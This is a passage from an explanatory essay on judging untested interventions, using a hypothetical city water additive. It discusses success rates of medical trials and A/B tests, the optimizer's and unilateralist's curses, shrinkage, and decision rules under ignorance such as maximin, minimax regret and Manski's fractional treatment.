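Scared Straight programmes had a similar history. To deter crime, they took young offenders, and young people thought likely to offend, to prisons, where inmates described life inside in frightening terms. The criminologist Anthony Petrosino and colleagues found nine randomized trials of such programmes, involving nearly a thousand people, and could pool the results of seven. The odds of a new offence were about 1.7 times as high among those who took part as among those who did not. If 30% of the comparison group went on to offend, about 42% of those who took part would. The comparison group simply did not attend, so the trials directly compared the intervention with the status quo.

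Both cases show that a plausible, well-meant intervention can do net harm for years without anyone noticing, but not how often this happens. Other interventions that were once untested, such as penicillin, turned out to be beneficial. People retell the harmful cases because the results were shocking, and Howick, Koletsi and colleagues note in *Most healthcare interventions tested in Cochrane Reviews are not effective* that critics of evidence-based medicine have questioned whether such celebrated examples are representative.

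### Counts from medicine

Investigators often fail to publish disappointing results, so the fairest count comes from trials identified before anyone knew how they turned out. *New treatments compared to established treatments in randomized trials* (Djulbegovic, Kumar and colleagues, 2012) combined four sets of such trials, with a total of 743 publicly funded trials and 297,744 patients. Two sets covered cancer, one covered neurological disorders and one covered a mixture of diseases.

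New treatments were slightly better than established ones on average. For the trials' primary outcomes, the pooled ratio of bad results was 0.91 in favour of the new treatment (99% confidence interval 0.88 to 0.95). For deaths, it was 0.95. Individual trial results were spread fairly evenly around no difference, with slightly more than half of the new treatments doing better than the established ones and few doing much better. The success rate had not changed in half a century.

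This balance is weaker support for a prior centred near zero than it looks, because it partly reflects how treatments get into trials. Doctors may ethically randomize patients only if they are unsure which treatment is better. A treatment that is obviously superior or dangerous should never reach a trial, so Djulbegovic and colleagues had expected a roughly even split. A drug in a randomized trial has also usually passed laboratory and early human studies, which the additive has not. The 743 trials are less than 1% of all randomized trials.

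In an earlier analysis of published trials, which the same review cites, 74% of company-funded trials favoured the new treatment, compared with 56% of those funded by governments or non-profit organizations. Companies may have better candidate treatments, or they may choose weaker comparisons or leave more failures unpublished. The percentages alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

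Howick and colleagues got a much less encouraging result. They randomly sampled 35% of the systematic reviews published between 2008 and early 2021 by Cochrane, an international organization that summarizes medical research. The sample contained 1,567 interventions that researchers had compared with a placebo, no treatment or usual care. Only 87 of these (5.6%) had high-quality evidence on the first main outcome, a statistically significant benefit, and a judgement by the review's authors that the intervention worked.

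It would be a mistake to read this as a 5.6% chance that a treatment works. Most interventions failed at the first condition, because only 158 had high-quality evidence on that outcome at all. Of those 158, 106 showed a significant benefit, which is 67%. So the study mainly shows how rare good evidence is. (The 67% is not a fair estimate either, since researchers may run large, careful trials mostly on treatments that already look promising.)

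Other counts of Cochrane reviews differ widely because they measure different things. Howick and colleagues cite one from 2001 that found good evidence of a positive effect for 22.5% of interventions, and one from 2007 that rated 56% as likely to be beneficial. *Cochrane systematic reviews as a source of information for practice and trials* examined 852 reviews from 2010 and 2011. In 48.5% of them, the authors judged at least one intervention effective, in 58.0% they found the evidence for at least one insufficient, and in 16.3% they advised against at least one or could not recommend it. These figures add up to more than 100% because a review can cover several interventions. The success rate in medicine thus ranges from about 6% to 56%, depending on whether unproven treatments count as failures.

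### Counts from software

Websites and apps are a useful second source of evidence, because large companies test thousands of changes in the same way. In an A/B test, a company shows a change to a random group of users and compares them with users who see the old version. Every change tested is one that a team thought worth building.

Most interventions fail when tested. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, collected success rates of 33% at Microsoft, 15% at its search engine Bing, 10% at Booking.com, Google Ads and Netflix, and 8% for Airbnb's search. They warn that companies may count successes differently. The pattern still fits Fisher's model, since the success rate falls as a product gets closer to its optimum. Bing (2013) likewise said its rate was below Microsoft's because engineers had already optimized the product.

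Newer figures are similar. Spotify's *Beyond Winning* (2025) put the success rate at about 12% in the two parts of the company that run about 80% of its experiments, and Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* (2026) repeated that figure. Some of these experiments test changes to the underlying systems that engineers make to keep the service running and don't expect users to prefer. The 12% figure therefore understates how often Spotify's attempts at improvement succeed.

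The failures in these counts are often changes that had no detectable effect. At Microsoft in the late 2000s, about a third of tested ideas improved the measure they were meant to improve, a third made no significant difference and a third made it worse. Two-thirds of the ideas failed, but about as many helped as did harm.

The balance seems to be worse at Spotify. The company's 2025 account says results in most products skew negative, especially in mature ones, because an improvement takes both a good idea and good execution, while a single bug is enough to make things worse. Rydberg (2026) reports in *42% of Spotify experiments get rolled back. That's the point* that teams withdraw 42% of their experiments after monitoring detects a deterioration. But the article is promotional, and elsewhere it says the 42% includes changes that improved nothing or improved it too little to be worth keeping.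 So 42% is best treated as an upper limit on the share that did harm.

These counts have an advantage over the medical ones because companies test changes earlier and with less filtering, so the changes are closer to untested interventions. But the measured outcomes are clicks, purchases and crashes, and a team can undo most changes within hours. There is no particular reason to expect the same ratio of help to harm for chemicals.

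### Why harms go unmeasured

All these rates depend on somebody having measured the harm, and in medicine often nobody has. Howick and colleagues found that the reviews quantified harms for only 577 of the 1,567 interventions, or 37%. They found evidence of a statistically significant harm for 127 of those, or 22%. If the remaining interventions did harm at the same rate, the total would be about 345. That is probably too high, because researchers look for harm where they expect it. The reviews quantified harms for 53% of drug treatments but only 11% of behavioural and psychological ones. Yet Scared Straight, a behavioural programme, did harm, so a low expectation of harm is not good evidence that there is none.

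One reason for the gap is that researchers know which benefit to look for before the study begins. People proposing a blood pressure drug know to measure blood pressure, but the drug could harm the liver, sleep or balance. In Fisher's terms, the intervention changes many traits, although its designer is aiming at only one.

A study large enough to detect the benefit may also be too small to detect the harm. Kohavi and colleagues give a common rule for the number of people needed in each group, 16σ²/δ², where σ is the standard deviation of the outcome and δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. By this rule, detecting a harm half as large as the benefit, on an equally variable outcome, takes four times as many people. Rare harms are even harder to detect. If a drug seriously injures one patient in 1,000, there is a 74% chance that a trial treating 300 people will include no such injury.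 At the same rate, an additive that a city of a million drinks every day would injure about a thousand people.

Harms can also appear later than benefits, or fall on people whom the study doesn't examine separately. Rydberg describes versions of both at Spotify. Users may respond to a novelty for a few weeks and then return to their old habits, and a change may improve the average user's experience while making it worse for one group. Users may also spend more time on the improved feature and less on something else they valued. To address these problems, Spotify requires teams to monitor a fixed list of measures in every experiment, none of which may get worse, whatever the team is trying to improve.

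Incentives probably widen the gap. A company that pays for a trial needs proof of benefit to sell the product, while any harm it finds can only count against the product. An official publicly associated with a programme has similar but weaker incentives.

The unmeasured effects of an intervention are sometimes benefits rather than costs. When the EPA analyzed its turbine rule, it put a figure on the costs but not on the health benefits. Companies have invoices for the equipment they must install, but no one has a record of the asthma attacks that were prevented. Effects go unmeasured when they are spread thinly over many people, arrive late, and no one is paid to look for them. With a drug or a new product these tend to be costs, but with a safety regulation they are often benefits.

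Published results that leave out an intervention's costs make it look better than it is. In the 743 trials, for example, new treatments had a slight advantage in the main outcome and survival. Side effects and expense could cancel out a small average gain in the main outcome.

### Using a base rate in place of an estimate

A base rate is the frequency of a result in a class of similar cases. If the city knows how often interventions of a certain kind help or harm, it can use those rates in its prior instead of assuming that help and harm are equally likely.

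Suppose the city keeps the symmetric prior's average gain and average loss, each about 33 units, and changes only the probabilities of help and harm. The mean net effect is then about 33 units times the difference between the chance of help and the chance of harm, and it depends heavily on the class the city chooses.

| Class of similar cases | Chance of help | Chance of harm | Mean net effect of the additive |
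|---|---|---|---|
| Random steps of 0.2 in Fisher's model (100 traits, distance 1) | 16% | 84% | −23 |
| Experiments at Spotify | 12% | at most 42% | −10 or better |
| Ideas tested at Microsoft in the late 2000s | one third | one third | 0 |
| New treatments in trials with public or non-profit funding | 56% | 44% | +4 |
| New treatments in trials that companies paid for | 74% | 26% | +16 |

A company selling the additive could cite the last row, and an opponent could cite the first. Statisticians call this the reference class problem. Every case belongs to many classes with different frequencies, and the frequencies do not determine which class to use. Most members of a broad class are unlike the additive, but a narrower class of more similar cases, such as chemicals that cities have added to drinking water, has few members.

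An estimate can mislead even when it comes from a class that looks right. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors applied CAST's result too broadly. The trial covered high-risk patients who had recently had heart attacks, but doctors later used its finding for people with diseases of the heart muscle and stable coronary disease, without direct supporting evidence. They had no estimate for these patients, so they relied on one from a similar group, for whom the drug may have been more dangerous.

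The table assumes that an average harm is as large as an average benefit, but most base rates don't show whether this is true. An additive that helps 56% of the time is still a bad choice if its harms are typically twice as large as its benefits. A base rate also does little to reduce uncertainty. If the city accepts the 56% figure, the mean rises to about 4 units, but the standard deviation stays at about 41.

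Base rates are more useful for interpreting a measurement than for replacing it. Kohavi and colleagues describe a test in which a new web page appeared to raise the response rate by 337%, from 3 of 82 visitors to 12 of 75. The result was statistically significant, but the test was so small that it had only about a 3% chance of detecting a realistic improvement of 10%. Even if a third of all changes work, the highest rate they list, the probability that this one had no real effect is 63%.

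Without any measurements, the city can still choose a reference class using the features that determine the odds in Fisher's model. These are how far the people who drink the water are from good health in the relevant respect, how large the dose is compared with what they already consume, how many processes in the body it affects, and how good the evidence is for its supposed mechanism. Adding a little of a mineral that people in the next valley have always drunk is a small change, so a prior centred near zero is reasonable. For a new compound that acts on many organs in a mostly healthy population, the prior should be centred well below zero until its makers can show good reason to expect a benefit.

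## How selection favours harmful interventions

Base rates describe the interventions available, but people adopt the ones that look best. That works well if their estimates are accurate. If the estimates are mostly noise, the interventions that look best are largely the ones people have overrated. This happens when one decision-maker ranks many options, or when many decision-makers assess the same option and any one of them can adopt it.

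### The optimizer's curse

Suppose a city compares ten water treatments, each with a true net effect of zero. An analyst's estimates of these effects are unbiased, meaning they are right on average, and their errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The city picks the treatment with the highest estimate. That estimate averages 1.54, so the city expects a gain from a treatment that has no net effect.

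*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name. The average disappointment grows with the number of options, from 0.56 with two to 0.85 with three and 1.16 with five.

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that the effect does not depend on the bell curve. The option the city chose has an estimate at least as high as that of the truly best option, or the city would not have chosen it, and its true value is no higher. It is therefore overestimated by at least as much as the truly best option. The estimate for the truly best option is unbiased, so its error averages zero, and the error for the chosen option must average zero or more.

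Ten identical options are the worst case. If three options have true values of −1, 0 and 1, the city picks the best one 73% of the time and the average disappointment falls to 0.54. The original paper printed 0.22, which *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) changed to 0.54. Shared errors also help, because if the analyst overrates every treatment by the same amount, the ranking is still correct.

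The usual statistical safeguards do not solve the problem. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) explains that an ordinary confidence interval generally loses its stated reliability when it is applied to the option selected for looking best. With the ten worthless treatments, a 95% interval around the best-looking one contains the true value of zero only 78% of the time. In nearly all the other cases, a worthless treatment looks significantly beneficial.

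### From disappointment to harm

Andrew Gelman points out in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that a decision may be the best available even when its value is overestimated. The "curse" is that a naive estimate of that value is too optimistic. For example, a city that picks one of ten worthless treatments is no worse off than before if it pays nothing for the treatment.

Now suppose that each of the ten treatments has a true net effect of −0.5, so doing nothing is better than any of them. On average, the best-looking treatment appears to have a net effect of about 1.04. At least one treatment appears better than doing nothing 97.5% of the time, so the city would almost certainly adopt a harmful one. If it had looked at only one treatment, it would have adopted it 31% of the time.

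If the true values instead vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, the best-looking treatment appears to be worth about 2.2 but is really worth about 1.1. The city is still much better off than if it had done nothing. In examples like these, choosing the highest estimate is worse than doing nothing only if the options are harmful on average.

When some estimates are noisier than others, choosing the highest can also favour untested interventions. *The best cause will disappoint you*, by the blogger titotal, simulates an evaluator ranking 30 charities by estimated lives saved per million dollars. The true effects varied around zero with a standard deviation of 100 lives. The errors in the estimates had a standard deviation of 50 for the well-studied half of the charities and 200 for the speculative half. The speculative charities were no better on average, but one of them came top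 93% of the time. Choosing the charity with the highest estimate in the well-studied half saved nearly twice as many lives as choosing the one with the highest estimate overall.

### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as a noisy measurement and combine it with a prior. Let E be the estimate, S the standard deviation of its error, M the prior mean, and T the standard deviation of the true net effects of comparable interventions. If both distributions are bell curves, the adjusted estimate is

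wE + (1 − w)M, where w = T²/(T² + S²).

A noisier estimate gets a smaller weight w, which pulls the result closer to the prior mean. Statisticians call this shrinkage. For the ten worthless treatments, T is zero because the true values do not differ, so w is zero and every estimate shrinks to the correct value.

In titotal's charity simulation, w is 0.8 for the well-studied charities and 0.2 for the speculative ones, so a speculative charity needs an estimate four times as high as a well-studied one's to rank equally. After this adjustment, the evaluator was as likely to underestimate the top charity as to overestimate it. It also chose correctly between the two groups about 75% of the time, up from about 30%.

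Shrinking an estimate towards zero corrects the city's expectations, but a positive estimate stays positive, so a single intervention that looked better than doing nothing still does. Shrinking towards a prior mean below zero, which a base rate might suggest, can turn a positive estimate negative and change the decision. Suppose an analyst estimates the additive's net effect at +50, with an error of standard deviation 40.

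| Spread of true effects (T) | Adjusted estimate, prior mean 0 | Adjusted estimate, prior mean −10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | +3 | −6 |
| 20 | +10 | +2 |
| 40 | +25 | +20 |

If the prior mean is −10, the same estimate is a reason to refuse the additive when the effects of similar interventions vary little, and to accept it when they vary a lot.

### When nobody trusts the prior

The correction depends on M and T, and both may be unknown for an untested intervention. Ben-Haim objects to the Bayesian remedy by asking where the distributions come from. titotal points out that evaluators see only estimates, never true effects, and that the spread of those estimates mixes real differences with errors. Good data could separate the two, but the uncertainty is usually already small where such data exist.

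*The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*, published on Coverage Critic by a former analyst at the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues that relying on a prior is a "wrong-way reduction". A wrong-way reduction replaces a hard problem with a simple method that requires something people do not have, in this case a well-founded prior. On this view, an invented prior makes a guess look like a calculation. The analyst recommends favouring options that look good under several different models, and funding work whose results people can observe soon enough to learn from.

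This is a fair objection to a precise corrected figure, but it does not justify using the raw estimate. Using the raw estimate means setting w to 1, which is right only if the error is negligible compared with the differences between interventions. That is also an assumption about T, and it is less plausible than most. A city can instead try every combination of M and T it considers reasonable. If the additive comes out ahead in all of them, the city does not need to choose one.

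The case for treating children for parasitic worms relies on follow-ups to a single study, which found surprisingly large gains in income. GiveWell therefore multiplies the estimated effect by 0.13, a figure based on judgement. titotal warns against adding a full correction for the optimizer's curse to this discount, since both adjust for the same lucky result.

Some corrections don't need a prior. Cross-fitting, for example, uses part of the data to pick the winner and the rest to estimate its value, then swaps the parts. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) compared several such methods and found that none was best for every purpose. Cross-fitting removed bias best when the treatments were about equally good, but the uncorrected estimates were best for deciding which treatment to adopt. Correcting an estimate can also make it more variable, which may leave a company with a well-tuned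 product unable to tell whether the winning change is better than what it already has. All of these methods need experimental data, so they cannot help with an additive that nobody has tried.

### The unilateralist's curse

In 1859 Thomas Austin, a landowner, had a dozen or two European rabbits brought to Australia for hunting. Many other people could have done the same. Austin reportedly said that a few rabbits could do little harm, but they multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses the case to illustrate what happens when each of several actors can intervene alone. The intervention goes ahead if the most optimistic actor favours it, whatever the others think.

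In their model, N actors all want the common good, and each goes ahead if its own estimate is above zero. Each estimate is the true value V plus an independent error. If F(x) is the probability that an error is below x, one actor refuses with probability F(−V), and all of them refuse with probability F(−V)ᴺ. The chance that at least one goes ahead is therefore

1 − F(−V)ᴺ.

Suppose the intervention's true value, V, is −1 and the errors in actors' estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single actor goes ahead 16% of the time. The chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50% with four actors, 58% with five and 97% with twenty, even though nobody in the model is selfish or biased. Adding an actor who knows the true value would not help, because that actor's refusal does not stop anyone else.

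This is worse than leaving the decision to one actor, but whether it is worse than never acting depends on what share of the possible interventions are good. Suppose that each is worth either +1 or −1. Five independent actors carry out almost all of the good ones and 58% of the bad ones. On average, they do more harm than good only if fewer than about 37% of the interventions are good. A single actor does more harm than good only if fewer than 16% are good.

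### Remedies for groups

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which actors reduce their willingness to act alone by enough to remove the group's bias. The table compares several ways to do this for five actors whose errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 1.

| Rule | Chance of going ahead if V is −1 | Chance of going ahead if V is +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Any one actor can go ahead | 58% | over 99.9% |
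| One designated actor decides | 16% | 84% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| Go ahead if the average estimate is above zero | 1% | 99% |
| All five must agree | under 0.1% | 42% |

Pooling the estimates works best in the model, but it requires the actors to find each other and share what they know, which may itself be dangerous. In one of the paper's examples, scientists have accidentally created an airborne form of HIV and disagree about whether to publish. They could not consult everyone able to make the same decision without spreading the information.

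Pooling also doesn't remove errors that the actors share. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, calculates that twelve judges whose biases have a correlation of 0.9 remove bias only about as well as 1.1 independent judges would. If the five actors' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the chance that their average wrongly favours an intervention worth −1 rises from 1% to 10%. The same correlation weakens the curse itself, because the chance that at least one of them acts alone falls from 58% to 41%.

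A majority vote requires less exchange of information, but someone has to decide who votes. Bostrom and colleagues note that a vote among those able to act may leave out people who thought the project was a bad idea and so never developed the means to carry it out. It also leaves out most of the people the project would affect. Where a vote is impractical, actors can defer to existing laws and customs, or imagine how the vote would go. Scientists have sometimes created their own procedure. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to suspend research that combined DNA from different sources, and they did so until scientists agreed on guidelines at a conference at Asilomar in February 1975.

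Actors who cannot communicate can still demand a higher estimate before going ahead. An actor's decision makes a difference only if everyone else refuses, so the actor should estimate the intervention's value on the assumption that they have. Suppose values of +1 and −1 are equally likely, and four others have refused because their estimates were below zero. Those refusals are about 790 times as likely if the value is −1 as if it is +1, so the fifth actor would need an estimate above 3.3 to outweigh them. If the others also demand higher estimates, their refusals are weaker evidence and the threshold is lower. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that when true values vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, the best common threshold is 0.54 for two actors and 1 for four.

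### Objections and the power to veto

Many people in history were right to act alone. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, though most of his colleagues with access to the documents would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues discuss his case and reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that a vote including outsiders might have supported Ellsberg. They also accept that acting alone may have done more good than harm overall, because other pressures held people back too much.

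*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that a general principle of conformity would slow progress further, because dissenters still face punishment, loyalty to friends still discourages them, and finding a better way of doing things is hard. The essay lists others who did good by acting alone, such as Oskar Schindler and Harriet Tubman. This list is no better evidence than the story of the rabbits, because in both cases the writers chose examples whose outcomes they already knew. Neither side has a count like the ones from medicine and software. The objection is stronger where the actors want different things, as Schindler and the Nazi authorities did, because the model does not apply when disagreement is not due to errors in estimating a shared good.

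Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks existing institutions often deal with the problem. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later stages of testing exist to catch such dangers. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and gives lead in petrol in the 1920s as an example of weak regulation. A water additive is more like the malaria drug if a regulator must approve it, and more like the lead if any water company can add it without asking.

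When any one actor can block an intervention, the curse reverses and selection favours the status quo. Each permanent member of the United Nations Security Council, for example, can veto a resolution that all the others support. If five agencies must all approve an additive worth +1, the chance that at least one refuses is 58%, the same as the chance that at least one of five independent actors carries out an intervention worth −1. The remedy reverses too, so an agency with a veto should be more reluctant to use it than its own estimate suggests.

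### Decision-makers with no estimate

Both curses come from trusting bad estimates, so they hardly apply to someone who has no estimate. As the error S grows, the weight w falls towards zero and the adjusted estimate approaches the prior mean, which is where a city without an estimate starts.

In the group model, too, large errors make the actors' choices almost unrelated to the value of the intervention. If the errors have a standard deviation of 10 instead of 1, at least one of five actors goes ahead 95% of the time when the true value is −1 and 98% of the time when it is +1. Whether the actors do harm on average then depends on the interventions available to them.

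The city can still ask how the additive came to be offered. If the company ran small, noisy tests on ten compounds and is selling the one that scored best, the city should discount the company's figures. If nine other cities have examined the additive and refused it, their refusals are evidence against it, but weaker evidence if they all relied on the same consultant.

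## Rules for choosing without probabilities

A city that declines to adopt a prior still has to decide about the additive, but it cannot use expected value. It knows only that the net effect, N, lies between −100 and 100. Economists and statisticians proposed several rules for such cases around 1950, and a much older rule treats every possibility as equally likely. The rules give different answers about the additive, so whether ignorance is a reason not to add it to the water depends on which rule the city has reason to follow.

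### What each rule implies for the additive

Maximin selects the option whose worst possible outcome is best. The additive's net effect could be as low as −100, and the net effect of doing nothing is 0 by definition, so under this rule the city should do nothing. Manski (2005), in *Fractional Treatment Rules for Social Diversification of Indivisible Private Risks*, calls the rule ultra-conservative, because a planner who follows it keeps everyone on a status quo with known results if there is any possibility that the new treatment is worse. For example, the city would also refuse an additive whose net effect could be anywhere from −1 to 100.

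Under maximax, the city should adopt the additive because its best outcome, 100, is better than the 0 from doing nothing. The same would be true if the additive's outcomes ranged from −100 to 1.

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise in 1951. The city chooses a weight h between 0 and 1 to express its optimism, and gives each option a score of

h × (best outcome) + (1 − h) × (worst outcome).

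The additive's score is 100h − 100(1 − h) = 200h − 100, which is above zero if h is more than one half. To find its h, the city can use a method from Luce and Raiffa's textbook *Games and Decisions* (1957). The city imagines a gamble that yields either 0 or 100 with unknown odds, then decides what certain gain would be just as good. If that gain is 30, h is 0.3, the additive scores −40, and the city should refuse it.

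Under the rule of equal probabilities, or Laplace's rule, the city treats all the possibilities as equally likely and compares averages. The average net effect is then 0, so intervening ties with doing nothing.

Minimax regret, which Savage proposed in 1951, compares each option with what would have been best. If the city does nothing and N is 100, its regret is 100. If it gives everyone the additive and N is −100, its regret is also 100. But if it gives the additive to half its residents, it gains 50 instead of 100 in the best case and loses 50 instead of 0 in the worst, so its regret is never more than 50.

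The table compares these results with those for a less promising additive, whose net effect lies between −100 and 50.

| Rule | N from −100 to 100 | N from −100 to 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | treat nobody | treat nobody |
| Maximax | treat everybody | treat everybody |
| Hurwicz | treat everybody if h is above 1/2 | treat everybody if h is above 2/3 |
| Equal probabilities | tie | treat nobody |
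| Minimax regret, all or nothing | tie | treat nobody |
| Minimax regret, splitting allowed | treat half | treat one third |

For the original additive, only maximin and Hurwicz's rule with a low h favour doing nothing, because they give extra weight to bad outcomes. A city may have good reasons for such caution, but the caution is a value judgement that does not follow from ignorance alone.

### The fraction to treat

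Suppose the city can add the chemical in only some districts, and that treating a fraction δ of the residents has a net effect of δN, where N is the net effect of treating everyone. N lies between −L and U, where L is the largest possible loss and U is the largest possible gain.

If N turns out to be negative, the city should have treated nobody, and its regret is at most δL. If N turns out to be positive, it should have treated everybody, and its regret is at most (1 − δ)U. Raising δ increases the first of these limits and reduces the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

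δL = (1 − δ)U, which gives δ = U/(U + L).

The largest regret is then UL/(U + L). For a range of −100 to 50, the city would treat 50/150, or one third, of its residents, and the largest regret would be about 33, compared with 50 if it treated nobody and 100 if it treated everybody. Unlike maximin, this rule uses both ends of the range. If N lay between −1 and 100, the city would treat 99% of its residents.

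Manski (2009), in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, applies the formula to a school district. Pupils there complete 2.7 of the four grades of high school on average, and a new summer programme might change that to anything from 0 to 4. The possible gain is 1.3 grades and the possible loss is 2.7, so the district should enrol 1.3/4, or 32.5%, of its pupils. (Once trial data exist, the same rule can favour treating everyone alike.)

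Manski prefers minimax regret to maximin because a choice with a small maximum regret is close to the best one whatever the truth is. He also objects to the custom of keeping the status quo until there is strong evidence for an innovation. This custom treats wrongly adopting an innovation as worse than wrongly rejecting one, and he sees no intrinsic reason for a planner to do the same.

Protecting against regret may worsen the average outcome. If every value of N between −100 and 50 were equally likely, N would average −25, and treating a third of the city would lose about 8 units on average compared with doing nothing. The rule doesn't account for this expected loss because it uses only the ends of the range.

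The fraction also depends on whether the city weighs gains and losses equally. Suppose its current welfare is 200 and the additive would change it to somewhere between 100 and 300. If the city weighs gains and losses equally (a linear payoff), it treats half its residents. If it values welfare by its logarithm, so that each further unit lost counts for more, Manski's formula gives 40%.

### A fatal epidemic with two treatments

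Manski's main example is an imaginary disease called x-pox. Everyone will catch it, and everyone who goes untreated will die. Researchers have two treatments and know that exactly one works, but not which. Taking both is fatal, and there is no time for a trial.

If the health agency gives everyone the same treatment, the whole population either lives or dies. If it gives each treatment to half the population, exactly half will survive. The community can hedge in this way, but an individual can't, because each person takes only one treatment. Manski thinks one can reasonably argue for either policy. If the disease arrived in two waves, splitting would also show which treatment to use in the second.

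When the two treatments are equally likely to work, the expected number of survivors is the same under both policies. Splitting removes both the chance that everyone lives and the chance that everyone dies. Splitting is therefore better only if losing the whole population is more than twice as bad as losing half of it. Many people would accept that it is, because the surviving half could rebuild.

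Splitting a population between treatments can lower the expected survival rate. In an earlier version of the example, experts agree that treatment A has a 30% chance of being the one that works and treatment B a 70% chance. People choosing for themselves would all take B, and a planner who maximizes expected survivors would also give everyone B, which leaves a 30% chance that everyone dies. Manski shows that a planner who instead maximizes the expected logarithm of the survival rate would give B to 70% of the population and A to the rest. At least 30% are then certain to survive, but the expected survival rate falls from 70% to 58%.

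The logarithm falls without limit as the survival rate approaches zero, so a planner who uses it will accept almost any other loss to avoid extinction. The additive cannot wipe out the city, so this argument for splitting is much weaker there. Doing nothing is also certain to be the worst choice for X-pox, but not for the additive, so the X-pox example supports dividing people between two uncertain treatments more directly than between a treatment and no treatment.

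### Objections to splitting

Under splitting, the city treats some residents and not others, although it knows of no relevant difference between them. In Manski's experience, people readily accept that investors should diversify but find diversifying treatments for humans controversial, because it seems to violate the principle of equal treatment of equals. He replies that splitting treats people equally beforehand, since each person has the same chance of receiving the treatment, even though only some end up receiving it.

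Democracies accept this kind of equality in some cases. Tax authorities choose people to audit at random, and courts choose people for jury service the same way. But taxes themselves aren't assigned at random, and people with the same income, deductions and exemptions owe the same amount. Manski also cites clinical trials, in which doctors randomize patients when they don't know which treatment is better. That comparison is weaker for a water supply, because patients volunteer for trials, while residents have to drink the water they are supplied.

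A lower dose might avoid the unfairness. If half the dose had exactly half the net effect, giving it to everyone would produce the same result in every state as giving the full dose to half the city. Manski shows that when a third treatment matches the best split in every state, giving it to everyone also minimizes the largest regret. But for an untested chemical, nobody knows whether the effect is proportional to the dose. A harm might appear only above some threshold, or a low dose might do no good.

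Fixed costs also count against splitting. Suppose N lies between −100 and 100 before the cost of dosing equipment, which is K however many people the city treats. If the city treats anyone, the best fraction to treat falls to (100 − K)/200. With K = 20, this is 40%, and the largest regret is 60, compared with 80 for doing nothing. With K = 40, it is 30%, and the largest regret is 70, compared with 60 for doing nothing. The city should therefore do nothing if the equipment costs more than about 33 units.

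Some interventions cannot be split. A country that releases a predator in half of a forest cannot expect it to stay there. Manski's example is climate policy. Governments could apply different rules to different emitters, but all emissions affect the same climate. A clinician with a single patient faces a similar limit.

When splitting is impossible, minimax regret favours acting if U is greater than L and doing nothing if L is greater than U. The city could toss a coin, which would lower its expected regret to 50 at either end of the original range. But it would still end up treating everybody or nobody, so its actual regret could be 100.

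### Where the rules go wrong

Maximin is usually criticised for ignoring everything except the worst case, and Savage's rule was meant to answer that criticism. Luce and Raiffa compare an option that yields either 0 or 100 with one that always yields 1. Maximin favours the certain 1, and would still do so if the 1 were 0.00001 and the 100 were a million. Schwarz gives a more vivid case in *Gustafsson on decision-making under ignorance*. You and a friend find a discarded plastic bag in a park. Your friend offers to pay you a million pounds unless the bag contains a red tetrahedron marked with certain initials in green, in which case you owe a penny. Under maximin, you should decline the offer because you could lose the penny.

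Maximin makes more sense against an opponent who will exploit any weakness, as in a game where one player's gain is the other's loss. Luce and Raiffa point out that nature is not such an opponent. For example, a chemical's toxicity does not depend on whether a city uses it.

Hurwicz's rule adds the best case but still ignores the outcomes between the best and the worst. Suppose one option has a value of 1 in 99 of 100 listed states and 0 in the last, while a second option has a value of 1 only in the last state and 0 in the rest. The two get the same score whatever h is. A defender can reply that a completely ignorant person has no reason to think the 99 states are together more likely than the one, since the number of states may only reflect how finely someone divided the possibilities.

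Minimax regret has a different fault, which the statistician Herman Chernoff considered very serious. Adding an option that nobody would choose can change the ranking of the others. Suppose the additive has a net effect of 60 if it works and −50 if it is toxic, and the city must treat everybody or nobody. A company then offers a rival product that would be disastrous if the additive works and mildly useful if the additive is toxic.

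| Option | Net effect if the additive works | Net effect if the additive is toxic | Largest regret without the rival | Largest regret with the rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Additive | 60 | −50 | 50 | 80 |
| Rival product | −200 | 30 | not available | 260 |

Without the rival, the city adopts the additive. With it, the city does nothing, although it has learned nothing about the additive.

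A new option can be informative. In Luce and Raiffa's example, a man in an unfamiliar restaurant orders salmon because he does not trust the steak. When he learns that the kitchen also serves snails and frog's legs, which he detests, he switches to steak. This is sensible because usually only good restaurants serve such things. But the rival product changes the city's choice even if the city learns nothing from its existence.

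Comparing options only in pairs would remove this effect, but it can produce a circle in which each of three options loses to another. A majority vote among the rules does not help either. Luce and Raiffa construct a case in which giving one vote each to maximin, a version of Hurwicz's rule and equal probabilities also produces a circle.

Hansson objects to equal probabilities because the result depends on how one divides up the cases, and the division can reverse the city's decision. If the two cases are "works" and "toxic", the average of the net effects in the table is (60 − 50)/2 = 5, and the city should adopt the additive. If the city divides "toxic" into "damages the liver" and "damages the kidneys", each with a net effect of −50, the average becomes (60 − 50 − 50)/3, or about −13, and the city should refuse, even though the chemical and the city's knowledge of it are unchanged.

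### Milnor's axioms

In *Games Against Nature* (1951), the mathematician John Milnor listed ten conditions that one might want a rule to meet and worked out which rules met them. All four rules in the table below satisfy the basic conditions, such as ranking every option and preferring an option that is better in every state. They differ on the following conditions, which Luce and Raiffa report.

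| Condition | Maximin | Hurwicz | Equal probabilities | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding an option leaves the ranking of the others unchanged | yes | yes | yes | no |
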